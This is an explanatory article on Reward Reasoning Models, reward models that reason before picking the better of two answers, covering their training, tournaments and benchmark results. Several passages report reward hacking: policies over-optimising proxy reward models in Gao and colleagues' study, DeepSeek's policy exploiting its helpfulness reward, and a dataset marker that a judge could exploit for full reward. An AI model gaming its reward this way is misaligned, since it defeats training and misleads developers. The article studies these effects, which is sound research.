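# Reward Reasoning Models: reward models that think before scoring

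## Reward models before they were trained to reason

A Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) is a language model that takes a query and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning, and names the better answer. Jiaxin Guo and colleagues at Microsoft Research, Tsinghua University and Peking University introduced it in *Reward Reasoning Model* (May 2025). Developers can use its judgments to train other language models or to pick the best of several answers that a model has produced.

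### Why training needs a reward model

Pretraining teaches a language model to produce likely continuations of text, which may not be helpful or true. Developers usually correct for this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and use those labels to train a reward model, which judges another model's answers. In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities differ from the fine-tuned model's, limits how far the policy can change.

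Reward models are needed because training produces more answers than people can score. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a training run that sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million answers, each of which needed a score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert labellers for a whole study. People can supply enough comparisons to fit a reward model, which then scores the answers during training.

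### Scalar reward models

The classic design outputs one number per answer and no text. Engineers take a fine-tuned language model and swap the layer that predicts the next word for a linear layer that produces a score, r. People supply comparisons rather than scores, so the method needs a formula that turns two scores into a probability of winning. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

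P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A with probability sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. The training loss for a labelled pair is −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. If they chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If they chose B, it is about 1.31, and the update lowers A's score and raises B's. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with another.

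A scalar reward model takes little compute because it scores each answer in one pass through the network. However, it gives no explanation for its scores, so nobody can tell from a score of 2 whether the model responded to a correct argument or a confident tone.

### Reward hacking

The reward model only approximates the judgments of the people it learned from, and reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score. This leads to reward hacking, where the policy gains reward without improving its answers. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

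Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and defined its verdicts as correct. Later work calls such a model a gold-standard judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold-standard judge's score. They did this both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

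Under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. This is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection beyond the peak makes the answers worse. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The best-of-N formula was chosen on data up to N = 1,000 and then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

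Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. The KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

The gold-standard judge was a model, so the experiment does not show how real people would have rated the over-optimised answers. However, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and have reduced it by combining several reward models or by scoring pessimistically.

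### Language models as judges

By 2023, general chat models were good enough that researchers could ask one which answer was better instead of training a reward model. Zheng and colleagues named this practice LLM-as-a-judge. In their setups, the judge picked the better of two answers, graded a single answer, or did either with a reference solution in the prompt. On first-turn questions from their benchmark, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, and counting as a tie any case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, those figures were 66% and 63%.

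The same experiments found biases that still affect how people build judges. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two similar answers in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. When an answer was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

The mathematics test matters most for later work. GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions in both orders, 20 judgements in all, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Some of these failures were on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. When the prompt told it to work out its own answer before grading, failures fell to 6 of 20, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the prompt into its own working. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate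 conversation and its solution was added to the grading prompt as a reference, failures fell to 3. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are thin evidence, but they suggested that reasoning before the verdict was worth the extra computation. Prompts of this kind became common. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, included the Arena-Hard judge, whose prompt has the model write a reference answer before it analyses the two candidates.

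Other groups fine-tuned language models specifically for judging; *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among the early ones.

### The generative reward models of 2024

A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text, with or without an explanation. In 2024, two groups trained such models and compared them directly with scalar reward models.

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied problems with a right answer, mostly in mathematics. Their simplest version fine-tuned a language model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. It performed about as well as, or slightly better than, a scalar classifier. Performance improved more when the model wrote a step-by-step check before answering. At test time, the team sampled 32 checks per solution and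 averaged the resulting probabilities.

In one example word problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for the bundle. The candidate solution treats $10 as the combined price, so it gets $8 for the bundle instead of $16. The scalar classifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier recomputed the bundle price in its written check and found the error, and its score after averaging was 0.0015.

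Choosing among solutions this way raised the share of grade-school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of such a gain comes from having any verifier at all. On a harder test, in abstract algebra, the underlying model solved 37.9% of problems unaided, 50% when a scalar classifier chose among 32 attempts, and 53.5% when the reasoning verifier chose. A language model that could see a reference solution wrote the example checks used as training data, and the team kept only those that reached the right verdict.

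Mahan and colleagues, at SynthLabs and Stanford, applied the idea to ordinary preference pairs, which have no reference solution. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reason about labelled pairs, then trained it on its own reasoning. Fine-tuning only on reasoning that ended in the correct verdict did not improve accuracy, which was 67.4%, against 67.75% for the same model when only prompted. Training the model to favour reasoning that led to correct verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones raised accuracy to 73.9%, level with the Bradley–Terry model and with an answer-only generative judge, which was trained to give its verdict without reasoning first.

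So on familiar data the reasoning bought nothing over a scalar model. The advantage appeared on unfamiliar data. After training on one set of maths, coding and logic problems, the reasoning judge scored 90.2% on held-out examples from that set, a little below the roughly 94% of the models that did not reason. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the order reversed:

| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench reasoning questions |
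|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | below chance |
| Answer-only judge | 70.8% |
| Untrained model, prompted to reason | 76.6% |
| Judge trained on its own reasoning | 87.2% |

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and their absolute numbers are now only of historical interest. Neither group ran the test that Gao and colleagues had made standard, which is to optimise against the judge and see what goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to train such verifiers with reinforcement learning and to use them as the reward when training other models. Mahan and colleagues listed reward hacking as an open question.

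### Rewards by rule, and where they stop

In January 2025 DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its R1 model, by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. A maths answer earned a reward if its final result matched the reference, and code earned one if it passed the tests. Answers that kept their reasoning inside designated tags earned a further reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also came to write much longer reasoning without being shown any examples of reasoning.

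The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Earlier RLHF mostly used an algorithm called PPO, which trains an extra network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings. It samples a group of answers to one question, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

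If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on the size of each change and a KL penalty. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal. GRPO can use rewards from either a rule or a learned judge.

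DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. But the alternative, rule-based rewards, works only when correctness can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness was hard to determine, and it named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes a similar limit in the wider field, where work on verifiable rewards had mostly covered maths problems, code and logic puzzles, whose reference answers are clearly structured.

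For everything else, DeepSeek went back to a scalar reward model. To train the one for helpfulness, it had its own chat model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The policy then learned to exploit this reward model. In one run, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage. R1's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 during that stage. Because GPT-4 judges that benchmark, the gain shows that training on one language model's preferences produced answers that another preferred, but not how much better people would find them.

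### Equal effort on easy and hard comparisons

By spring 2025, rules gave reliable rewards on a narrow set of tasks, and learned reward models covered the rest less reliably. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues attributed part of this weakness to existing reward models applying "nearly uniform computational resources across all inputs". Such a model spends about as much computation on two answers to a simple factual question as on two long derivations, one of which contains a single error.

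The criticism that reward models use the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems fits scalar models exactly, since they score every answer in one pass through the network. It fits the generative models of 2024 less closely because they could write a longer check for a harder problem, although Zhang and colleagues generated 32 checks for every solution regardless of difficulty. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported that its R1 model used fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, a behaviour it learned from training on questions with checkable answers. A labelled preference pair also has a checkable answer, because the judge either picks the labelled winner or does not. Guo and colleagues trained RRM on that basis, while other teams were building their own reasoning judges, including DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1.

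## How the Reward Reasoning Model is built and trained

RRM uses the architecture of an ordinary language model, Alibaba's Qwen2, and writes its judgments as text. Its input is always a query and two answers. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues say they set this limit to leave more of the output for reasoning.

### From prompt to verdict

The model uses a prompt adapted from the code repository of RewardBench, the benchmark on which Mahan and colleagues had tested their judges. The prompt labels the answers "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" and gives rules for choosing between them. For a harmless query, the model should first consider how honestly, precisely and closely each answer follows the instruction, and then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. For a harmful query, the model should put safety first. An answer that contains more or less than requested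 counts as imprecise. The order and length of the answers should not affect the judgment, and the model may not declare a tie.

The model writes its reasoning, closes it with a tag, and then puts the winner's name inside LaTeX's \boxed command, where a program can find it. The model card for *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a full example in which the query is "How do I detail a car?" and the two answers are a short paragraph and a long guide with numbered steps. RRM-32B summarises both and notes that the short answer lacks the steps someone would need to do the job. It then checks the long answer against the rule on precision, finds nothing unnecessary, and picks it. The verdict is reasonable, but the winner is also far longer, so the example is not evidence that the warning about length works.

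Ties are not allowed, so the model must pick a winner even when both answers are bad, and a win means only that it preferred one answer to the other. In one published transcript, the task is a coding problem about powers of three that rules out loops and recursion. RRM-32B writes that neither assistant gave the solution it expected, restates the rule against answering "neither", and chooses one anyway.

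### Training on right and wrong verdicts

Each training example is a preference pair. RRM earns +1 if it names the labelled answer and −1 otherwise, and GRPO turns these rewards into updates. For every pair, the model writes 16 separate judgments. Suppose 12 of them pick the labelled answer:

- The mean reward is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.87.
- Each right judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.87, or about +0.58.
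- Each wrong judgment gets (−1 − 0.5) / 0.87, or about −1.73.

The update applies to the whole text of each judgment, including the reasoning. Replacing the −1 reward with 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.

As in any GRPO group, the model learns nothing from 16 judgments that all agree, which happens often on easy pairs. If the model judges a pair correctly 95% of the time, all 16 judgments will be right in 44% of groups. Most of the learning comes from pairs on which its judgments differ.

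The reward depends only on the final verdict, so a bad argument that ends on the labelled answer gets the same reward as a good one. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by chance, whereas a lucky guess is rare in maths because a problem has many possible wrong answers. The method relies on good arguments reaching the right verdict more often than bad ones over many samples.

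Guo and colleagues used batches of 128, a sampling temperature of 0.6 (which keeps some randomness in the judgments) and a coefficient of 0.001 on the KL penalty. Prompts could be up to 4,096 tokens long and judgments up to 8,192. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for the 7B model and half that for the 32B model.

### Where the preference pairs came from

The training pool held about 420,000 pairs. The two released models drew on it in different proportions:

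| Source | Pairs | Origin of the label | Share of 32B training | Share of 7B training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 80,000 | Source dataset | 62.5% | 71% |
| Tülu 3 | 80,000 | Source dataset | 12.5% | 14% |
| New answers to Tülu 3 prompts | 80,000 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 14% |
| Questions with known answers | 180,000 | Rule-based check | 12.5% | None |

For the GPT-4o pairs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4o chose between them. For the rule-checked pairs, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrote several answers to each question from WebInstruct-verified, Skywork-OR1, Big-Math-RL and DAPO-Math. A program checked each answer, and the team paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question. They also removed the intermediate thinking from all the answers, so RRM learned to judge only finished answers.

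Both models trained mostly on Skywork-Reward data, so the figure of 420,000 is misleading about what they learned from. Rule-checked pairs, which have the most objective labels, make up 43% of the pool but supplied only an eighth of the 32B model's training and none of the 7B model's.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in version 0.2 of that collection. In about 30% of the data, mostly maths and code, every rejected answer contained a marker that opens a chat turn and no accepted answer did. A judge could earn full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker. Chen and colleagues removed those pairs before training their own judge. Guo and colleagues mention no such filter. If their Skywork pairs had the same flaw, it affected roughly a fifth of the training of both RRMs.

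Wrong labels are also a risk because GPT-4o makes mistakes, and GRPO can amplify the effect of those mistakes. Suppose RRM judges a pair correctly 15 times out of 16, but the label is wrong. The one incorrect judgment matches the label and gets an advantage of +3.87, more than six times what a correct judgment received in the example above.

Hugging Face's *Reward Reasoning Models* page offers two checkpoints, RRM-7B and RRM-32B, both last updated on 21 May 2025. It has no datasets, so outsiders cannot inspect the exact training pairs. The team also trained a 14B version for its scaling tests, but that version is not on the page.

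### How far RRM did without reasoning traces

Every RRM started from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on the output of R1. Chen and colleagues put the size of that training set at 800,000 examples. These base models could already write long chains of reasoning and check their own steps, and Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adapt this skill to comparing answers. They used no worked examples of judging, and the reward depended only on the final verdict. They say that RRM develops its reasoning "without requiring explicit reasoning traces as training data", but this is true only of the reinforcement learning stage.

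We can't tell from RRM's experiments how much the head start mattered, because all of them began from a model that had it. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary chat model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.5%, and to 90.8% with a more structured prompt. Fine-tuning the model on examples of judging, then applying reinforcement learning, brought it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though by these numbers most of the gain came from it. Stability may be a better reason to use the examples, because when they trained a 14B model without them, its reward dropped sharply near the end of the run.

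### Ranking more than two answers

Guo and colleagues use one type of tournament to pick a single winner from many answers in best-of-N selection, and another to give every answer in a group a reward when training a policy with GRPO.

To reward every answer, they run a round robin, in which each answer meets every other answer, and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In the standard version, the expected chance that A beats B is

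P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so an Elo rating can do the same job in training as a scalar model's score. But the ratings come only from matches within one group, so they cannot compare answers to different queries.

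The Reward Reasoning Model picks a single winner through a knockout tournament, which pairs the answers at random, drops the losers and repeats until one answer is left. Eight answers take four matches, then two, then one. Each match removes one answer, so n answers take n − 1 matches, compared with n(n − 1)/2 in a round robin.

In a knockout, one wrong verdict against the best answer eliminates it. If RRM picks the better answer in 90% of matches and its errors are independent, the best of 8 answers survives all three rounds 73% of the time, and the best of 32 survives all five rounds 59% of the time. In a round robin, the same mistake is only one loss in 7 matches for 8 answers, or in 31 matches for 32.

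Majority voting can reduce such mistakes in either tournament. RRM judges the same pair several times, reasoning afresh, and the more common verdict decides the match. Voting helps with random errors but not with a consistent bias. If a judge favours long answers in most of its samples, the vote will favour them too.

### What the comparisons cost

| Answers to rank | Scalar model | RRM, knockout | RRM, round robin |
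|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 passes | 7 comparisons | 28 comparisons |
| 32 | 32 passes | 31 comparisons | 496 comparisons |

A knockout needs about as many comparisons as a scalar model needs passes, but each comparison takes far more computation because RRM processes two answers and then runs the network again for every token it generates. According to the conference slides for *Reward Reasoning Model*, RRM's reasoning on RewardBench averaged 320 tokens for safety questions and 848 for reasoning questions.

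At 848 tokens per comparison, RRM generates about 5,900 tokens to find the best of 8 answers by knockout and about 23,700 to rate them all by round robin. For 32 answers, the totals are about 26,000 and 421,000. Using five votes per match would multiply each total by five. The round robin's practical advantage is that all its matches can run at once, while each knockout round has to wait for the previous one.

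Computing Elo ratings from only a sample of the possible matches saves a lot of computation when the group of answers is large. When Guo and colleagues used RRM-32B to train another model, they generated 8 answers per query and drew 4 random opponents for each, which makes 32 matches. This is four more than the 28 matches in a full round robin.

### Four similar judges

Four other reasoning judges appeared in April and May 2025. Their developers also used GRPO and rewarded verdicts that matched a label, but they prepared their models differently or asked for a different kind of output.

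In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained **DeepSeek-GRM**, a judge that writes its own principles for each query and then scores any number of answers, each from 1 to 10, so it can rate eight answers without a tournament. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on sampled judgments that agreed with the labels, leaving out examples that were too easy. For a more reliable result, the judge repeats the process and adds up the scores. A separate scalar reward model can filter out the weaker judgments before the scores are added.

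Chen and colleagues built RM-R1 from ordinary chat models, which they first fine-tuned on about 8,700 examples of judging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the examples, and OpenAI's o3 corrected the roughly one quarter that reached the wrong verdict. During reinforcement learning, the prompt tells the judge to solve a reasoning question itself before comparing the answers, or to write a weighted rubric if the query is a chat request. They also trained versions from the same distilled models as RRM, without the 8,700 examples. These versions use the same reward and KL coefficient as RRM, so they nearly repeat its recipe on different data.

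*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs and no human labels. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. *J1* showed the judge every pair in both orders and tested a reward given only if both verdicts were right. A judge that always picks the first answer gets no reward under this rule, whereas RRM's rule would reward it whenever the answer labelled better came first. In an 8B model, *J1*'s both-orders reward cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on one set of answers whose correctness can be checked. The main J1 models were trained on both orders but without this reward.

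In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special training in long reasoning, to reason at length. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge each pair of responses ten times, then fine-tuned Llama on the longest judgment that reached the right verdict, for about 6,000 pairs. Choosing the longest judgment gave better accuracy than choosing the shortest. Reinforcement learning then cut the average judgment on the benchmark RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800, with almost no change in accuracy.

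## What the authors' experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested whether written reasoning improves a judge by training a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same data and from the same base models as RRM. DirectJudge reads the same query and two answers but names the winner without reasoning first. The comparison is close to fair, but it may slightly favor RRM because DeepSeek had tuned the base models to reason at length. An ordinary chat model might make a better answer-only judge.

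### RRM against DirectJudge

Guo and colleagues ran both judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 queries that each come with a better and a worse answer. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, the queries fall into four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets an answer from a strong model against one from a weaker model.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) contains trick questions and subtle differences. Most of it comes from a collection built to fool language-model judges, in which the worse answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different request.
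- Safety (740 pairs) rewards a judge for preferring refusals of dangerous requests, and for preferring real answers when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against buggy code, and reference maths solutions against faulty ones written by a model.

The overall score below is the plain average of the four.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
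|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |

All of RRM's advantage comes from maths and code, where reasoning added 7.4 points at 32B and 10.5 at 7B. Averaged over the other three categories, DirectJudge is ahead by 1.4 points at 32B and 0.8 at 7B. The 32B RRM does worse than DirectJudge on hard chat, and the 7B RRM does worse on safety. The four-point loss on hard chat is about 18 pairs out of 456, so some of it could be chance, but the gains on maths and code are much too large for chance to explain.

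Mahan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2024. A judge understandably gains from checking a calculation or tracing a program, but it is less obvious how several hundred words of deliberation help it predict which of two chat answers a person would prefer.

### The scalar model that scored higher

A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, beat every version of RRM on this benchmark. It scored 94.3 overall, with 98.1 on reasoning and 89.9 on hard chat. RRM-32B scored three points lower overall, even though its training data included the Skywork-Reward pairs, which the scalar model's developers assembled.

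RRM did better against other judges that write text. The model card for *Reward Reasoning Model* lists GPT-4o at 86.7, DeepSeek-R1 at 84.9 and DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 86.0. The 32B version of RM-R1 that starts from the same distilled model scored 90.9, which suggests that the recipe works about equally well on different data. On the PandaLM test set, which measures agreement with human preferences, RRM-32B scored 78.8%, compared with 78.7% for DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained as a judge, and 76.6% for the Skywork model.

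A high RewardBench score also may not mean that a reward model is useful. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with each of several reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance after training.

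### Picking the right answer out of 32

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), to resemble what a reward model faces in training. For one part, they took questions with checkable answers and sampled 32 answers to each from a single model. They removed questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. They also removed any that had no right answer among the 32, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

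Guo and colleagues used three of PPE's five question sets: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics) and GPQA (difficult science). RRM chose one answer from each 32 by knockout tournament. These are the percentages of questions on which each judge ended up with a correct answer:

| Judge | Average | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 67.0 | 44.0 |
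| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 56.9 | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| RRM-7B | 66.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 49.2 |
| RRM-32B | 77.4 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 61.1 |
| RRM-32B, five votes per match | 79.7 | 91.8 | 83.0 | 64.3 |

The Skywork model scored 98.1 on RewardBench's reasoning questions but was more than 20 points behind RRM-32B on PPE. The way the two tests were built probably explains much of this. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right answer is a reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model, so a judge could do well by recognising the style of each. In PPE, the same model wrote both answers, so style is a much weaker clue and a judge has to find the mistake.

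GPT-4o's low score is harder to interpret because the model received a different prompt, which asks for weighted criteria and the index of the best candidate. The prompt may account for part of its 21-point deficit.

Guo and colleagues left out two of PPE's question sets, coding and instruction-following. Prompted judges had looked weakest on these sets. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer in only 54% of coding pairs and 58% of instruction-following pairs. RRM's PPE results therefore come from the subjects where a language-model judge was most likely to do well.

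### One right answer and one wrong answer

PPE also has a pairwise version, in which the judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The table combines results from Guo and colleagues with earlier ones from Frick and colleagues, who rounded to whole percentages.

| Judge | Tested or reported by | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Guo and colleagues | 55.0 | 46.2 | 44.7 |
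| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Frick and colleagues | 54 | 63 | 53 |
| Athene-RM-70B (scalar) | Frick and colleagues | 77 | 79 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5, prompted | Frick and colleagues | 81 | 86 | 63 |
| J1-Llama-70B, 32 samples | Guo and colleagues | 79.9 | 88.1 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B, one judgment | Guo and colleagues | 80.5 | 94.3 | 67.4 |

Two of the Skywork scores that Guo and colleagues list are worse than chance, and the MATH score is 17 points below the one Frick and colleagues found for a model of the same name. Even with the higher scores, the Skywork model was among the weakest scalar models that Frick and colleagues tested. Athene-RM-70B is a better baseline. RRM-32B's lead over it is smaller, at 3 to 4 points on general knowledge and about 8 on science, but still 15 in maths.

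RRM-32B also beat J1-Llama-70B, averaging 80.7 to 78.2, even though J1 is a reasoning judge with more than twice as many parameters and combined 32 samples for each verdict. Nearly all of the difference comes from MATH, and the two score within a point of each other on the other sets. J1 started from Llama, while RRM started from a model that had learned from R1's output, so either the starting model or the training method could explain the gap.

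In a separate maths experiment, Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write 8 answers to each MATH problem. Taking the most common final answer, without a judge, solved 86.8% of the problems. At least one of the eight answers was right for 91.7% of problems, which is the maximum any selection method could reach. Using RRM-32B to choose the answer solved 90.4%, about three quarters of the way from the majority vote to that maximum.

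The strongest competitor, a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, scores each step of a solution separately and reached 88.5%. RRM-7B's headline result of 88.7% is slightly higher, but it used eight votes per match. With one judgment per match, RRM-7B got 88.2%.

### More votes

Guo and colleagues present RRM as a way to improve judgments by using more computation at test time. Their results support this, but the gains from repeated voting are small. Five votes raised RRM-32B's average pairwise accuracy on PPE from 80.7% to 81.7%.

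If a judge were right 80% of the time on every pair, with independent errors, a majority of five votes would be right about 94% of the time:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

At the opposite extreme, a judge that is always right on four fifths of pairs and always wrong on the rest scores 80% no matter how often it votes. RRM-32B is much closer to this extreme, because when it gets a pair wrong, it usually repeats the mistake on a fresh attempt.

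On RewardBench, sixteen votes also raised RRM-32B's overall score only slightly, from 91.2 to 91.9. Its hard chat score rose from 81.1 to 81.4, well below that of DirectJudge, which gives a single verdict without reasoning. RRM-7B gained more overall, going from 82.2 to 84.8, but using the larger model is a better use of compute. If judgments are about equally long, sixteen from the 7B model take roughly three and a half times as much compute as one from the 32B model and score over six points lower.

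Voting helped more in the best-of-32 test, where five votes added 2.3 points for RRM-32B. An answer has to win five rounds there, so small improvements in each match accumulate.

Guo and colleagues also compared the two types of tournament on the eight-answer maths problems. With single judgments, RRM-32B scored 90.0% in a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. Using eight votes per match raised these scores to 90.4% and 90.5%. A knockout with single judgments takes 7 runs of the judge, while the full round robin for Elo ratings takes 224 with eight votes per match, so the half-point gain took 32 times as much computation. The ceiling of 91.7% left little to gain, and a harder set of problems might have separated the methods more.

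### Longer reasoning

RRM can also use more computation by reasoning for longer. Guo and colleagues tested this on RewardBench by capping the number of reasoning tokens. If RRM had not finished by the limit, they cut the reasoning off and gave the model up to 100 more tokens to state its verdict. RRM-32B had never needed more than that to report a decision, and the small allowance kept the model from continuing to reason in its answer. Accuracy rose with the limit for the 7B, 14B and 32B models.

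This is good evidence that interrupting RRM hurts its performance, but weaker evidence that a judge needs long reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained RRM with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and its reward didn't encourage it to finish early, so a judgment that stops partway may have covered only the first answer. A judge trained under a short limit would learn to put the decisive checks first. DirectJudge-32B, trained to use no reasoning at all, scored 90.4 on the same benchmark. A fairer experiment would train a separate judge for each limit and compare them. Think-RM came closer to this, and its shortened judgments were almost as accurate as its long ones.

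Guo and colleagues also argue that RRM adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. The conference slides for *Reward Reasoning Model* give the average number of reasoning tokens in each RewardBench category, shown here beside RRM-32B's accuracy:

| Category | Average reasoning tokens | RRM-32B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 422 | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 364 | 81.1% |
| Safety | 320 | 90.7% |
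| Reasoning | 848 | 98.3% |

RRM's reasoning varies a lot in length and is longest for maths and code. But it is shorter for hard chat than for ordinary chat, even though RRM makes the most mistakes on hard chat. Length seems to depend more on the kind of task than on how difficult the comparison is. These are averages over categories, so the reasoning may still be longer for the harder pairs within each one. Hard chat answers may also be shorter and leave less to discuss.

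### What reinforcement learning changed in the reasoning

RRM-32B was trained from a distilled model that could already reason. To see what their training had changed, Guo and colleagues counted how many of each model's judgments contained certain keywords.

| Pattern | Example keywords | Base model | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing approach | "alternatively", "another way" | 33.7% | 40.6% |
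| Checking | "wait", "verify" | 52.8% | 63.3% |
| Comparing | "compared to", "more" | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Breaking the problem down | "break down" | 16.9% | 8.4% |

Guo and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards self-checking and thorough comparison, and suggest it is a key reason for RRM's accuracy. The word counts are too weak to support these claims, because a judge can write "wait" without finding an error, and "more" appears in almost any comparison. The counts also don't separate correct judgments from incorrect ones, which would be the natural way to check whether these habits help.

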